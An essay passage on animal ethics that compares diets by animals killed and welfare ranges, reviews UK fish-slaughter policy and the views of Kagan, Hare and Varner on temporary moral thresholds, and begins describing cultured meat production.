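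At least one species of fish also does well on the mirror test, a famous test of intelligence. In 2019 the Japanese biologist Masanori Kohda and colleagues put coloured marks on the throats of four cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish. Three of them looked in a mirror and then scraped their throats on the sand. Critics suggest that they mistook the marks for parasites. Broom's pigs ignored their marks, so by this test alone wrasse would deserve better treatment than pigs, which hardly anyone believes. Scientists have studied farmed fish, such as carp and salmon, much less closely.

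### Giving up beef and pork

Suppose Anna eats 20 kg of beef and 20 kg of pork a year. After reading about cattle that open locks and pigs that play video games, she decides to eat 40 kg of chicken instead.

The world produces about 360 million tonnes of meat a year, and FAO's *World production of meat, main items* (2024) gives shares of 34% each for chicken and pork and 19% for beef. Dividing the meat from each kind of animal by the number killed gives an average of about 206 kg per bovine, 87 kg per pig and 1.7 kg per chicken. These figures are rough because the shares are for 2022 and the counts for 2021. The weights generally include bone.

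The table assumes that farmers kill cattle at two years, pigs at 180 days and chickens at six weeks.

| Meat eaten in a year | Animals killed | Days those animals lived on farms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 kg of beef | 0.10 | 71 |
| 20 kg of pork | 0.23 | 41 |
| Beef and pork together | 0.33 | 112 |
| 40 kg of chicken | 24 | 1,010 |

Anna's new diet kills more than seventy times as many animals as her old one, but it involves only nine times as many days of farmed life, because chickens die so young. Days are the better measure for someone worried about how animals live, while deaths are better for someone who thinks killing is the main wrong.

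The example leaves out chickens that die before slaughter, the fish in animal feed, and the possibility that a farm cuts production by less than the amount a shopper stops buying. *Animal Product Impact Scales 2026* (Bryant, 2026) describes a more detailed model that includes these effects. Its estimates for the United States and Britain are similar, with chicken, fish and eggs involving the most suffering per serving and dairy products the least. Sliced chicken luncheon meat ranks worst of 97 American products, at more than nine days of suffering per serving. Bryant warns that universities and governments trying to cut carbon emissions can overlook these differences in suffering. Chicken does produce far less carbon than beef, which gives an environmentalist a good reason to make Anna's switch, but that reason is unrelated to the intelligence of cattle.

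Counting every day of life equally probably understates the harm of chicken farming, because days also differ in quality. A steer on good pasture may enjoy most of his 730 days, while a broiler chicken spends its last days on legs that can barely hold it.

Switching to fish could raise or lower the number of animals killed, depending on the species. The Animal Welfare Committee's figures for 2020 imply that the average Scottish salmon weighed about 5.1 kg at slaughter and the average British rainbow trout about 0.95 kg, so 40 kg would be about eight whole salmon or 42 trout. Trout of that size are at least a year old, so together the 42 would have spent more than 15,000 days on farms. Both species are carnivores, so farmers feed them partly on other fish.

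Anna can still defend her choice by arguing that a day in a chicken's life counts for less than a ninth as much as a day in a pig's. Caplan's view doesn't support this, because his graph is almost flat between insects and cows, so he gives a chicken's pain nearly the same tiny weight as a cow's. On his view, she has made something that hardly matters about nine times worse.

### Welfare ranges

Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project is the most ambitious attempt to supply the missing number. An animal's welfare range is the distance between the best and worst experiences it can have. The project's *Welfare Range Estimates* compares the ranges of 11 farmed species with that of humans, which is set at 1. If the worst pain a human can feel scores −100, a species with a range of 0.5 can feel nothing worse than −50.

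This measures how intense an animal's feelings can get, not how bad its actual life is, and it gives no extra weight to being human. The project assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the best pleasure is good. It also assumes hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, so someone who thinks that friendship and achievement matter in themselves would rate the animals lower.

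Nobody can measure intensity directly, so the researchers used proxies, which are observable traits that might indicate it. Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* counts 90. Some concern feeling fairly directly, such as whether painkillers change an animal's behaviour, or whether it plays or shows something like anxiety. Others are cognitive, such as reversal learning. The cognitive proxies are based on the idea that feelings evolved to guide choices, so an animal that makes more complicated choices may need a wider range of feelings.

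A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how proxies turn into a range. Suppose researchers look for ten traits. A person has all ten, and a hen has six. One model counts the traits and gives the hen 0.6. Another cubes that figure to get 0.22, on the assumption that traits reinforce each other, so that each additional one adds more than the last. Nobody knows which model is right, and some of the hen's six traits are in doubt, so a computer repeats the calculation thousands of times. Each time, it randomly picks a model, a set of traits and an answer to whether hens are sentient at all, weighted by how likely the researchers think each option is. The median is the middle result.

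The table gives the published medians, with the values below which 5% and 95% of the results fall.

| Animal | 5% | Median | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |

The salmon's median is about a ninth of the pig's, but the researchers suspect that this is largely because scientists have studied fish less. They are 70% confident that, if all these animals are sentient, no farmed vertebrate on the list has a range more than twice as wide as any other's.

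Cattle are not among the 11 species, so Anna's calculation uses the pig's figure for them. Her beef and pork come to 112 × 0.515, or about 58 human-equivalent days, and her chicken to 1,010 × 0.332, or about 335. Switching to chicken still makes things nearly six times worse. This assumes that a typical day on a chicken farm is as bad for a chicken, relative to the worst it could feel, as a typical day on a pig farm is for a pig. Welfare ranges cannot show whether that is true.

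The result is even worse for trout. Rethink Priorities has no welfare range for them, but if they had the salmon's range of 0.056, 42 trout living for a year would be equivalent to about 860 human days. If they had half a pig's range, the total would be nearly 4,000.

### Counting neurons instead

An alternative is to weight animals by the number of nerve cells, or neurons, in their brains. This is attractive because scientists can count neurons. They dissolve a brain, stain the neurons' nuclei and count a sample under a microscope, a method that the Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped to develop. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, pigs about 2.2 billion and chickens about 220 million.

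A chicken therefore has a tenth as many neurons as a pig, and Anna's diet involves nine times as many days. The two nearly cancel out, and her switch becomes slightly better for animals. (Cattle have bigger brains than pigs and probably more neurons, which would help her further.)

But the result depends on which neurons we count. Most human neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. If we count only those in the cerebral cortex, or in the corresponding region in birds, the pallium, a human has roughly 16 billion, a pig 300 million and a chicken 60 million. The pig then has five times as many as the chicken instead of ten, and by this count switching from pork to chicken is bad again.

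| What a day counts for | Beef and pork | Chicken | Effect of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every animal | 112 | 1,010 | 9 times worse |
| Median welfare range | 58 | 335 | 5.8 times worse |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 2.9 | 2.6 | 10% better |
| Neurons in the cortex or pallium | 2.1 | 3.8 | 1.8 times worse |

Neuron counts are hard to defend as a measure of suffering. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, but it would be strange to conclude that an elephant's toothache is three times as bad as a person's. People with larger brains do not seem to feel more pain than people with smaller ones. Neuron counts can reasonably be used as weak evidence alongside other kinds, but then Anna cannot base her case on the one row of the table that favours her.

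### Can anyone trust these numbers?

Many of the traits in the Moral Weight Project are forms of learning and problem-solving. They serve only as evidence of how much an animal can feel, though including them may seem to conflict with the argument that intelligence is irrelevant to pain. Someone who then applied a graded view to the project's figures would risk counting the chicken's limited abilities against it twice.

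The reply works only if cleverer animals feel more intensely, which nobody has shown and even Caplan doubted. A version of the species overlap argument also applies. A newborn baby would lack most of the cognitive traits on the list, so scoring it like a hen would give it a narrow range of feeling. Defenders can say that they are scoring typical adults of each species, and that we have better evidence about babies, whose brains and cries resemble those of older humans. This seems right, but it shows how weak the cognitive proxies are when better evidence is available.

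Missing research lowers an animal's score too. If nobody has tested carp for a trait, they get no credit for it, although they may have it. Birch's team dealt with this by treating a low grade as a sign that little is known about the animal. That is harder with a number such as 0.056, because people tend to multiply by it, as Anna just did.

The chicken's results also vary widely, from 0.002 to 0.869, so a chicken's worst pain might be almost as bad as a person's or hundreds of times less bad. Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, calls the project valuable and the most comprehensive attempt at such comparisons, but thinks many people in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, trust its figures too much.

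Defenders answer that everyone who chooses between beef and chicken implicitly uses some weight. Treating a chicken as worth nothing is also a guess, and the evidence from lame birds makes it a poor one. A comparison between two animals may also be more reliable than either number alone, because the low results for chickens and pigs probably come mostly from the same pessimistic models, so the errors partly cancel. The chicken's figure is 40% of the pig's at the bottom of their ranges, 64% at the median and 84% at the top. Anna's switch would be an improvement only if the chicken's figure were below 11% of the pig's. The switch could still be better, since all the models could be wrong in the same way, but ordinary uncertainty is not enough to justify it.

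Multiplying the number of animals killed by their median ranges gives about 24 billion for chickens, 4 billion for farmed fish, 0.7 billion for pigs and 0.2 billion for cattle. The weight given to each chicken is not tiny, but a critic may still feel that sheer numbers have settled the question. People kill more than fifty chickens for each pig, so chickens would outweigh pigs in total even if each counted for only a thirtieth of a pig.

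The critic has a much stronger case when the weights are minute. Suppose a hectare of farmland holds a billion tiny worms and mites, each given a weight of one millionth. Together they would add 1,000 human-equivalent days every day, three times the total for Anna's chickens over a whole year. Any choice about food would then depend mainly on how it affected worms and mites. In September 2026, under a forum post also called *Animal Product Impact Scales 2026* (2026), Vasco Grilo asked whether Bryant and colleagues had considered leaving out effects on wild animals. Grilo was very uncertain whether expanding farmland makes things better or worse for soil invertebrates.

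One reply, which Birch proposes, is to refuse to multiply until there is real evidence of sentience. Another is that nobody knows whether more mites would be better or worse, as with insects, so a total can't guide decisions. Lameness clearly harms a chicken, and only the size of the harm is in doubt. This is a good reason to use welfare ranges to compare farm animals, but to distrust them when comparing a field of cattle with the animals in the soil beneath it.

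### Thirty years of advice on killing fish

We don't need this arithmetic to decide whether a trout should be unconscious when someone cuts its gills. British advisers have made recommendations about this since 1996. The Farm Animal Welfare Committee (1996) said most of that year's proposals were for good practice, with legislation where necessary. The trade website The Fish Site describes them as the first of three calls for detailed rules on stunning and slaughter.

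The Farm Animal Welfare Committee's 2014 *Opinion on the welfare of farmed fish at the time of killing* recommended that farmers stun all fish before killing them. The committee's advice contributed to a review by the European Commission, which found poor practice in several countries but concluded in 2018 that voluntary measures would be enough.

British law prohibits causing farmed fish avoidable suffering when they are killed, but exempts them from the detailed rules that protect other farmed animals. A trout farm therefore doesn't have to stun its fish before killing them, as an abattoir generally must with pigs.

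The Animal Welfare Committee, FAWC's successor, repeated the advice in 2023 and went further. It wanted the government to:

- require stunning in the water or immediately after a fish leaves it, with a back-up method available;
- outlaw slow chilling in iced water, suffocation, water saturated with carbon dioxide, and cutting the gills of conscious fish;
- require cameras at slaughter sites, and keep the recordings for 90 days.

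The committee also wanted protection for cleaner fish, the lumpfish and wrasse that salmon farmers keep to eat sea lice. Scottish producers raised 15.1 million of them in 2020. The rules on killing had not covered them because farmers do not keep them for food, but that makes no difference to what the fish feel.

Its discussion of eels resembles the campaigners' argument about boiling lobsters. People often kill eels by chilling and salting them, and research suggests that an eel may still respond to painful stimuli after 12 minutes in iced water. Because electrical stunning is quicker and kinder, the committee thought the usual methods might already be causing avoidable suffering, but it left that for the authorities and the courts to decide.

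In December 2025 Defra promised to put humane slaughter requirements for farmed fish into law, subject to a consultation. Asked for a timetable, the minister Angela Eagle said in January 2026 that details would follow "in due course", according to Parallel Parliament's *Fish Farming* (2026). On 20 October HERBIVORE CLUB (2026), in *Thirty Years to Decide How Fish Should Die*, reported that there was still no draft legislation. The campaigning newsletter also said that three government bodies had told the charity Animal Equality they did not routinely inspect fish slaughter in England and Wales. One of them replied that officials inspect fish farms and investigate reports of cruelty. Scotland has scheduled welfare visits to fish processors.

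HERBIVORE CLUB supports inspections but points out that an inspector could check only how a trout died, not whether anyone should have killed it. Regan would also have asked whether the killing was justified, at least for animals he counted as subjects-of-a-life. Someone who thinks a fish has no plans for death to frustrate may see less of a problem with killing it, but has just as much reason to want it unconscious first.

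The industry has adopted some protections without a law requiring them. The RSPCA's assurance scheme certifies about 70% of Scottish salmon, and every salmon processor already has cameras because assurance schemes require them. New rules would probably cost trout farms more, since many are very small businesses. The Animal Welfare Committee suggested that inspections could be proportionate to size. It noted that farms selling small amounts of their own poultry already face less supervision than large slaughterhouses but must meet the same principles of humane killing.

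## Practical lines: Kagan, Hare and the case for temporary thresholds

Ministers deciding how trout farms may kill their fish, and shoppers choosing between beef and chicken, need rules they can use before researchers agree on how much a fish or a hen can feel. Two philosophers have described what such rules should look like. Shelly Kagan, of Yale University, thinks that animals count for less than people and sorts them into a few broad ranks. R. M. Hare (1919–2002), an English utilitarian, thought that equal interests count equally but that people should mostly follow simple rules instead of calculating. Both fitted their rules to the limits of the people who would follow them. If those limits can change, a rule that is excusable today may not be excusable in thirty years, and the people who rely on it may have a reason to help change it.

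### Why Kagan rejects equal consideration

Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, outlines the argument of his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He calls equal consideration unitarianism and sees a lot in its favour. Unitarians need no separate theory for animals, because the principles that cover people cover animals too. They can also explain why a rescuer should save a drowning person before a drowning mouse, since the person has much more to lose. According to Kagan, unitarians run into trouble when they hold other beliefs that most people share.

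Many people think the distribution of well-being matters as well as the total. If men were extremely well off and women extremely badly off, something would be wrong however high the total was. Mice are far worse off than people, since their lives are short and have little room for friendship, knowledge or achievement. Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, quotes Kagan as saying that if mice count equally, we should shift resources from people to mice, perhaps by leaving out expensive cheeses. Kagan finds this absurd and infers that a mouse has a weaker claim than a person to a share of well-being.

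Kagan makes a similar argument about rights. *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (Brouwer and van der Deijl, 2020) mentions his example of Tom, who is stranded on a desert island and thinking of killing fish to survive. Most people who believe in rights think nobody may kill one innocent person to save another. If fish had the same right, Tom would have to starve. Kagan's solution is to let rights vary in strength, so that the lower an animal's status, the less good it takes to justify harming it.

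Kagan's positive argument has two premises. The first is that the features which make an individual matter, such as the capacity for well-being and the ability to form preferences and act on them, come in degrees. The second is that, unless something prevents it, an individual with more of these features should count for more. Since they are mostly features of the mind, a more intelligent animal will usually have a higher status. One formula he considers multiplies an individual's well-being by its status, so a pain of 10 in an animal with half a person's status would count as 5.

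Kagan worries that readers will take this as a defence of modern farming. He calls the present treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions" and thinks animals count for far more than people ordinarily admit. His book does not argue for that verdict, because he thinks philosophers first need a detailed theory of status, which they are far from having.

### From a sliding scale to six ranks

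If status rises smoothly with mental capacity, some people rank above others. Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation. It does not bother him much, because the difference between two people is tiny beside the difference between a person and a fly. For readers it does bother, he proposes "practical realism", the idea that moral rules should suit the people who use them, whose knowledge and willingness to act are limited. The more levels of status the rules contain, the harder it is to tell which animal belongs where, and the more mistakes people will make. Kagan therefore expects the best rules to contain no more than about half a dozen levels, with all normal adult humans on the same one.

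People would usually assign an animal's moral status by its species, or by a wider group such as birds, because nobody can test each animal's mind before dealing with it. Kagan compares this to the rule against harming the innocent. Breaking that rule would occasionally do more good, but people would often misjudge when. Obvious exceptions to judging animals by group would still be allowed. If a vitamin enabled a golden retriever to discuss its plans for next summer, the dog should have a person's status.

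Kagan offers these ranks as an illustration and says he knows too little about animals to insist on them.

| Rank | Kagan's examples |
|---|---|
| Persons | Normal adult humans |
| Animals closest to persons | Dolphins, whales, squid, great apes |
| Highly intelligent animals | Dogs, pigs, parrots |
| Middle animals | Rabbits, cows, squirrels |
| Lower animals | Other birds, fish, reptiles |
| Lowest animals | Insects, spiders |

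Pigs share a rank with dogs, so anyone who accepted this list would have to treat pigs much better than farmers do now. Chickens fall under "other birds" and share a rank with fish, but later in the same essay, where Kagan describes what most people think, chickens are with rabbits, a step above fish. Squid are at the top of the animals, although Birch and colleagues found much less evidence about squid than about octopuses, which the list leaves out. These slips hardly matter in an illustration, but in a law they would make a great difference to how chickens are treated.

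Practical realism also gives Kagan a reason, which Caplan lacked, for including flat stretches in his scale. Kagan rejects any scale that is flat only across the range of normal human minds, because he cannot see what would make that range special. His own scale has several flat stretches, each there because people cannot reliably draw finer distinctions at that point.

So the number of ranks depends on how well people can judge animals. Kagan admits that the best number might turn out to be two, with one rank for persons and another for all animals. It might even be one, which would mean giving persons and animals equal consideration because people can't be trusted with anything more complicated. He thinks this underrates people. But Piazza and Loughnan's pork eaters valued a clever pig less than an equally clever tapir, so they may not judge animals fairly enough to sort them into five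 groups.

### Can Kagan trust his examples?

Brouwer and van der Deijl answer the argument about mice with an example. Suppose someone who gives extra weight to whoever is worse off has $10 to spend on either a malaria net for a person or an expensive cheese for a mouse. To use invented numbers, say the mouse's well-being is 1 and the person's is 50, and divide each benefit by the recipient's level. The cheese adds 0.1 to the mouse's well-being, which counts as 0.1 (0.1 ÷ 1). The net adds 20 to the person's, which counts as 0.4 (20 ÷ 50). The net counts for more, even though each unit of benefit to the mouse gets fifty times the weight. If the net added only 2, it would count as 0.04, less than the cheese, so the reply depends on the numbers. They add that people may not know how to help mice at all, since the cheese could disturb their habitat.

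Crummett thinks this misses part of Kagan's point, which is that the gap between mice and people does not seem unfair. He compares it with the gap between humans and elves in fantasy stories. Elves have minds much like ours, so on Kagan's view they have the same status, but they live for centuries. Readers object when poor people die younger than rich people, but they do not think that elves owe humans compensation for their shorter lives. Crummett's explanation is that people mind inequalities caused by other people much more than natural ones. If they are right to make this distinction, the gap between mice and people is no injustice even if mice count equally, and Kagan's argument fails. If they are wrong to make it, Kagan has no reason to trust his reaction to the mice.

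I think this defeats the argument about distribution, and it does not help farmers' case. A sow in a crate is badly off because people put her there.

Kagan also appeals to cases in which a person and an animal have the same amount at stake. If a human and a mouse have equally painful toothaches, he thinks it more important to relieve the human. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, agrees, but because toothache also harms the person by interfering with work, learning and friendships. He suggests a fairer test, in which a person and a dog each stub a toe, feel equal and unexpected pain, and immediately forget it. Lloyd thinks the two pains matter equally. Kagan agreed when Lloyd first described the case to him, but later leaned towards giving the human's pain more weight, though less strongly than in the toothache case.

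Brouwer and van der Deijl raise a related problem, which is that Kagan counts a person's capacities twice. A richer mind already increases what the person can gain or lose, and Kagan then uses the same mind to multiply the result. Where the mind makes no difference to the pain, it is hard to see why it should count at all. If a villain forces someone to choose whether a human or an animal will suffer a fixed amount of pain and then forget it, why does it matter that the human can appreciate fine art? Rachels made a similar point about grades and penicillin.

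In a review of *How to Count Animals, more or less*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo distrusts nearly all of Kagan's examples. He argues that people underestimate animals' minds and blame animals for limits that come from their surroundings. People also have a motive to rank animals low, because a higher rank would force them to change how they live. Kagan could tell people to round their estimates up, but Sebo replies that the same biases would affect how far they round. He prefers to start from the general principle of equal consideration and accept what follows. That principle also has to seem right to someone, but people can test it on cases involving humans, where their habit of eating animals is less likely to bias them.

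The dispute makes less difference to farming than one might expect. Sebo thinks that even on Kagan's view animals should often come first in practice, because their suffering is enormous and people cause much of it and could stop a lot of it without making their own lives much worse. Brouwer and van der Deijl report that Kagan expects his theory to require at least vegetarianism.

### Where to put impaired humans

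The species overlap argument applies to Kagan's view, because if abilities determine status, a human with a cow's abilities has the same status as a cow. He softens this conclusion with what he calls modal personhood, which gives an individual extra status for what he or she could have been. A woman with severe brain damage from a car accident could have been a person in the full sense if the accident had not happened, whereas a cow could have been one only in a world very different from ours, if at all.

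Lloyd asks why a near miss should matter. He compares a child whose parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before the birth with one whose family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, but nobody thinks that this child has a stronger claim to help. Lloyd also points to an asymmetry that Kagan himself finds puzzling. Kagan lets good luck raise an individual's status, though bad luck leaves much of it intact. If a dog is born by a fluke with a human mind, Kagan gives it a person's status and makes no deduction for what it could easily have been.

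Practical realism might help instead. Kagan suggests that the best rules could place severely impaired humans just below persons, at different levels according to severity, or level with everyone else except in the most extreme cases, but he is not prepared to choose. Lloyd doubts that a rank could be broad enough to include both Einstein and a person with a cow's abilities without also including the cow. Coarse ranks can ignore small differences, but the difference between Einstein and that person is large.

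Kagan's remaining reason for ranking impaired humans higher is motivation. If people could not bring themselves to treat impaired humans no better than animals with similar minds, a rule telling them to do so would be useless, and a better rule would protect those humans more. But the protection would then depend on how other people feel, and the same reasoning could lower the rank of pigs in a country whose people could not bring themselves to give up pork. Selter, in *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, a review of the book, would have liked to know how practical realism avoids favouring species that resemble us or are useful to us. Kagan could reply that he means what people are capable of, not what they would prefer, and that almost anyone is capable of eating something other than pork. This reply is fair, but it requires telling inability from reluctance.

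### Hare's two levels

Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, people work out which action or rule would best satisfy everyone's preferences, counted equally. At the intuitive level, they follow simple rules learned so thoroughly that breaking them feels wrong. A being with unlimited knowledge and no bias, whom Hare called an archangel, would need only critical thinking. Ordinary people, as Berkey explains, lack information and tend to skew their calculations in their own favor, so they do better to follow good rules most of the time. They should think critically when rules conflict, when a case is new, or when they have time to evaluate the rules.

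A good rule is therefore not always the one that would have the best results if people applied it perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives the example of a rule allowing adultery when a marriage is breaking up anyway. People who easily fool themselves would apply it to marriages that were not breaking up, so a simple ban might do more good.

Rules about meat can be compared in the same way. Some utilitarians believe that eating meat from animals that lived well does good on balance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each helping of such meat does 1 unit of good, each helping of factory-farmed meat does 10 units of harm, and a vegetarian meal does neither. Over 100 meals, people with the flexible rule slip 20 times, because it is hard to know where restaurant meat comes from, and people with the strict rule slip 5 times.

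| Rule | Result if people never slip | Result with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Eat only meat from animals that lived well | 100 × 1 = 100 | (80 × 1) − (20 × 10) = −120 |
| Eat no meat | 0 | −(5 × 10) = −50 |

The flexible rule is better for archangels, but the strict rule is better for these people. With only 5 slips each, the flexible rule would be better for them too, scoring 45 against −50 for the strict rule.

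Hare himself chose something like the flexible rule. According to the blog Animal Ethics (2005), he called himself a demi-vegetarian, by which he meant someone who eats little meat and is careful about what kinds. He and his wife ate little or no meat at home and occasionally ate it in restaurants when there was no obvious alternative. He said that gardening had influenced his diet more than argument had.

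Hare argued that happy people are glad to exist, and that this gives a reason to create more happy lives, including those of animals. He concluded that a short happy life is better for an animal than none, so farmers may raise animals that live well and kill them for food. He also thought that people who buy a little carefully chosen meat influence farmers more than vegetarians do. Singer doubts how far the argument about happy lives can justify eating meat. In the National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011), he notes that if creating happy lives is good, then presumably the planet should hold as many happy beings as possible. Defenders of meat then need a reason to prefer happy people to the largest possible number of happy beings.

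### Varner's rules and Delon's critique

Varner used Hare's two levels to write everyday rules for treating his three classes of animal, and Delon sets them out in *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism*. Under these rules, every society should forbid the unnecessary killing of sentient animals and require respect for their interests, which rules out factory farming and industrial fishing. But Varner does not count humane farming as unnecessary killing, because he thinks a total ban would do more harm than good, at least now.

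Varner expects the rules to change with circumstances. He thinks Native Americans were once justified in driving bison to their deaths, although the hunts caused great suffering and sometimes killed more animals than people could use. People with modern technology would not be justified. He says a society also always needs "utopian" ideas that it cannot yet carry out but that shift what people regard as normal. His main example is a plan to let bison roam the Great Plains in huge numbers and to kill some on the spot for meat, with as little stress as possible. Individuals who live by such ideas before everyone else does "move the goal posts of common morality" for later generations.

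Delon accepts this picture of moral change but thinks Varner's ideal is too modest. A utopia is meant to motivate people to change, he argues, and one in which people still eat animals may only confirm what they already believe. Promoting humane farms also takes time away from work on alternatives to meat. Delon admits that too distant an ideal can discourage people, but he thinks there is plenty of room for something more ambitious than humane beef.

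Delon's doubt that farmers can both respect animals and regard them as replaceable comes from an objection that Bernard Williams made to Hare. Williams argued that a moral rule works because of how the people who hold it see things. Someone who respects a cow sees her as valuable in herself. At Hare's critical level of thinking, the same person is supposed to see that respect as a way to produce the most welfare, and the cow as replaceable by another. Williams thought nobody could hold both views together for long. Hare answered that a general can think about tactics and overall victory at the same time. That may be true of generals, whose tactics serve their overall aim, but meat eaters have a motive to let the view that animals are replaceable override their respect for them.

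In 2017 Varner himself argued that people should not think of their pets as replaceable, because doing so is incompatible with loving them. Delon asks why respect for a farm animal should be any different. He concedes that a rancher who knew his bison might be able to respect them and still see them as replaceable, but doubts that shoppers who have never met the animals could. He says the problem would disappear if more people could do this than he suspects.

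### The stopgap argument

Kagan, Hare and Varner all accept rules that are less than ideal because people are less than ideal. That makes it possible to argue that any line now in use between protected and unprotected food animals is a stopgap:

1. The evidence behind the line is incomplete.
2. If the line is in the wrong place, animals just below it pay for the mistake.
3. What excuses the line is that people will not accept a stricter one at present.
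4. What people will accept can change, partly through the efforts of those who rely on the line.
5. So people who rely on the line have a reason to help change what others will accept.

Varner comes closest to making this argument. He treats his own rules as provisional, and thinks it would be wrong to force an animal activist's way of life on everyone now. But he expects that this could become feasible, and that activists make it easier by changing attitudes in advance. He stops short of the conclusion because he regards their efforts as beyond what duty requires. Delon goes further, arguing that if a moderate ideal is a step towards a radical one, somebody has to start promoting the radical one now. Birch's case for acting without certainty supports the second step.

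The conclusion follows because anyone who uses an obstacle as an excuse has a reason to try to remove it. A man who says he cannot repay a loan because he has no job has a reason to look for one, and his excuse gets weaker the longer he fails to look. Similarly, someone who agrees that hens deserve better treatment but says shoppers will not pay for it has a reason to try to persuade shoppers, or to support farmers who can provide it cheaply. This reason is stronger the more the animals suffer and the more likely the effort is to work.

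A line can also be too generous and protect shrimps that feel nothing, needlessly burdening the people who catch and cook them. But when a precaution is as easy as killing a lobster with a knife, taking it unnecessarily is a small mistake.

#### Are all lines arbitrary?

One could object that every legal line is partly arbitrary and nobody apologises for it. A country that lets people vote at 18 could have chosen 17, but that does not oblige its citizens to campaign for a lower age. Moral theory cannot do without arbitrary thresholds either, according to the paper on them discussed earlier.

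The argument is that the line leaves out animals its own defenders think may deserve protection, not that the line is arbitrary, so this objection does not answer it. Similarly, people who think 17-year-olds can vote as well as 18-year-olds have a reason to support lowering the voting age. The two cases also differ because a 17-year-old will be able to vote within a year, while a trout left out of the rules on stunning will not qualify by growing older.

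#### Could a line be permanently right?

Singer's line at sentience may never need to move. Its defence does not depend on what the public will accept, so the stopgap argument does not apply to it. The argument does apply to the lists of species that legislators write to put the line into practice, but these lists need more research and regular review rather than persuasion.

A hierarchy could be permanently right in a similar way. If Kagan is correct, people will always count for more than pigs, but his ranks would still be temporary. He says there could be more ranks if people were better at judging animals, and he thinks most people would now place animals far too low. The argument gives Caplan no reason to change anything, because he defends his discount as a moral truth and not as the most that people will accept. It is aimed at people who already believe that farm animals deserve better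 but think the present rules are the best anyone can expect.

They might reply that human nature sets the limit, and that people will always want cheap meat. Human nature may set some limits. But Varner's example of bison hunting shows that new technology can make a practice indefensible, and Wilks's study of children suggests that adult attitudes come partly from upbringing.

#### Do compromises make people complacent?

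Some animal activists think that partial measures do harm by making people comfortable. Simple Heart's *Ethical Meat Can't Solve the Problem of Animal Cruelty (Podcast)*, an activist newsletter, applies this to campaigns that ask people to eat less meat. It accepts that eating less meat is good, but questions why eating some animals would be all right if eating animals is wrong. It also suggests that such campaigns may turn a moral question into a matter of prudence, and cites a study of a day-care centre that began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now thought of lateness as something they could pay for.

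The comparison is loose, because people who cut down on meat are not paying anyone for permission to eat the rest. It would fit better if they thought their meat-free days earned them the right to eat meat on other days. Psychologists describe a similar pattern, moral licensing, in which people treat the good they already do as all anyone could ask of them.

A line that people openly describe as temporary should be less likely to have this effect than one they describe as humane or ethical. Delon thinks an ideal needs a timeline and a definite audience. A law could include something similar, such as the review of evidence every three years that Crustacean Compassion wanted. Without a date, a temporary line can easily last for decades.

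### Do partial measures lead to further change?

The evidence is thin. Delon relies mainly on a 2015 study by the psychologist Hank Rothgerber, who compared vegetarians with conscientious omnivores, people who eat meat only if they think it was produced ethically. The omnivores were less likely to believe they should follow their diet strictly, broke it more often and felt less guilty when they did. This supports the table above, in which people with the flexible rule slip more. But the two groups chose their own diets, and stricter people may be more likely to become vegetarians. The comparison also cannot show whether the omnivores were moving toward giving up meat.

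Hare thought most people were not ready for full vegetarianism, and Varner cites statistics in support, though he agrees with Delon that the matter is still open. The most persuasive message need not describe the best diet. Suppose a campaign asking people to halve their meat persuades 100 of them, and a campaign asking them to give it up persuades 30. If nobody changes further, the first removes as much meat as 50 people eat, and the second as much as 30 people eat. The second would do better if its 30 converts each persuaded one more person to give up meat while the 100 who halved theirs persuaded nobody. Only a study that followed both groups for years could show which happens.

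Animal Ethics describes how its author's diet changed. He gave up red meat in 1981, turkey in 1982 and chicken about twenty years later. In 2005 he was still eating fish, such as sardines, and eggs from free-roaming hens. So a partial measure did lead to others, but slowly, and one man's history cannot show what most people do.

British law also has a mixed record. The law on animal experiments first covered one species of octopus and now covers squid too, but crabs and farmed fish still lack the protections that advisers recommended. In Washington, a ban on octopus farming led to a bill to stop sales, which suggests that passing a small law can encourage its supporters to ask for a bigger one. The ban was also easy to build on because the state had no octopus farmers to oppose it.

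People who eat less meat as a compromise also need to think about which meat they cut. Animal Ethics describes a personal decision to cut red meat first, as many people do, but Anna's example suggests that anyone cutting down for the animals' sake should start with chicken.

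## Cultured meat: how it is made, what it costs and where it is legal

Varner thought that new technology could make a way of getting food indefensible, as he believed it had with driving bison to their deaths. Cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells outside an animal's body, might make farming animals for meat indefensible too. In 1931 Winston Churchill predicted that people would escape "the absurdity of growing a whole chicken" to eat only the breast or wing (Flynn 2026, in *Sunday Edition*). Whether or not cultured meat would answer the moral objections to farming, it cannot replace much farmed meat unless companies can make it cheaply and sell it legally.

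### From a cell sample to a nugget

The American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides production into four steps in *Human Food Made with Cultured Animal Cells* (2025):

1. Workers take a small sample of tissue from an animal, select suitable cells, and grow and store a stock of them, known as a cell bank.
2. They put some of the banked cells into a sterile tank, or bioreactor, filled with a nutrient liquid. As the cells multiply, workers move them to larger tanks.
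3. When there are billions or trillions of cells, workers add other nutrients, proteins or surfaces to cling to, so that the cells turn into muscle, fat or connective tissue.
4. They harvest the cells, then process and package them much like other food.

Taking a cell sample need not harm the animal, but companies do not always take cells from a live animal. Upside Foods, a Californian company, grows chicken from embryonic cells. In *Upside Foods Inc v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services*, the appeals judge Brasher (2026) reports that a trial judge in Florida described the cells as coming from a slaughtered bird.

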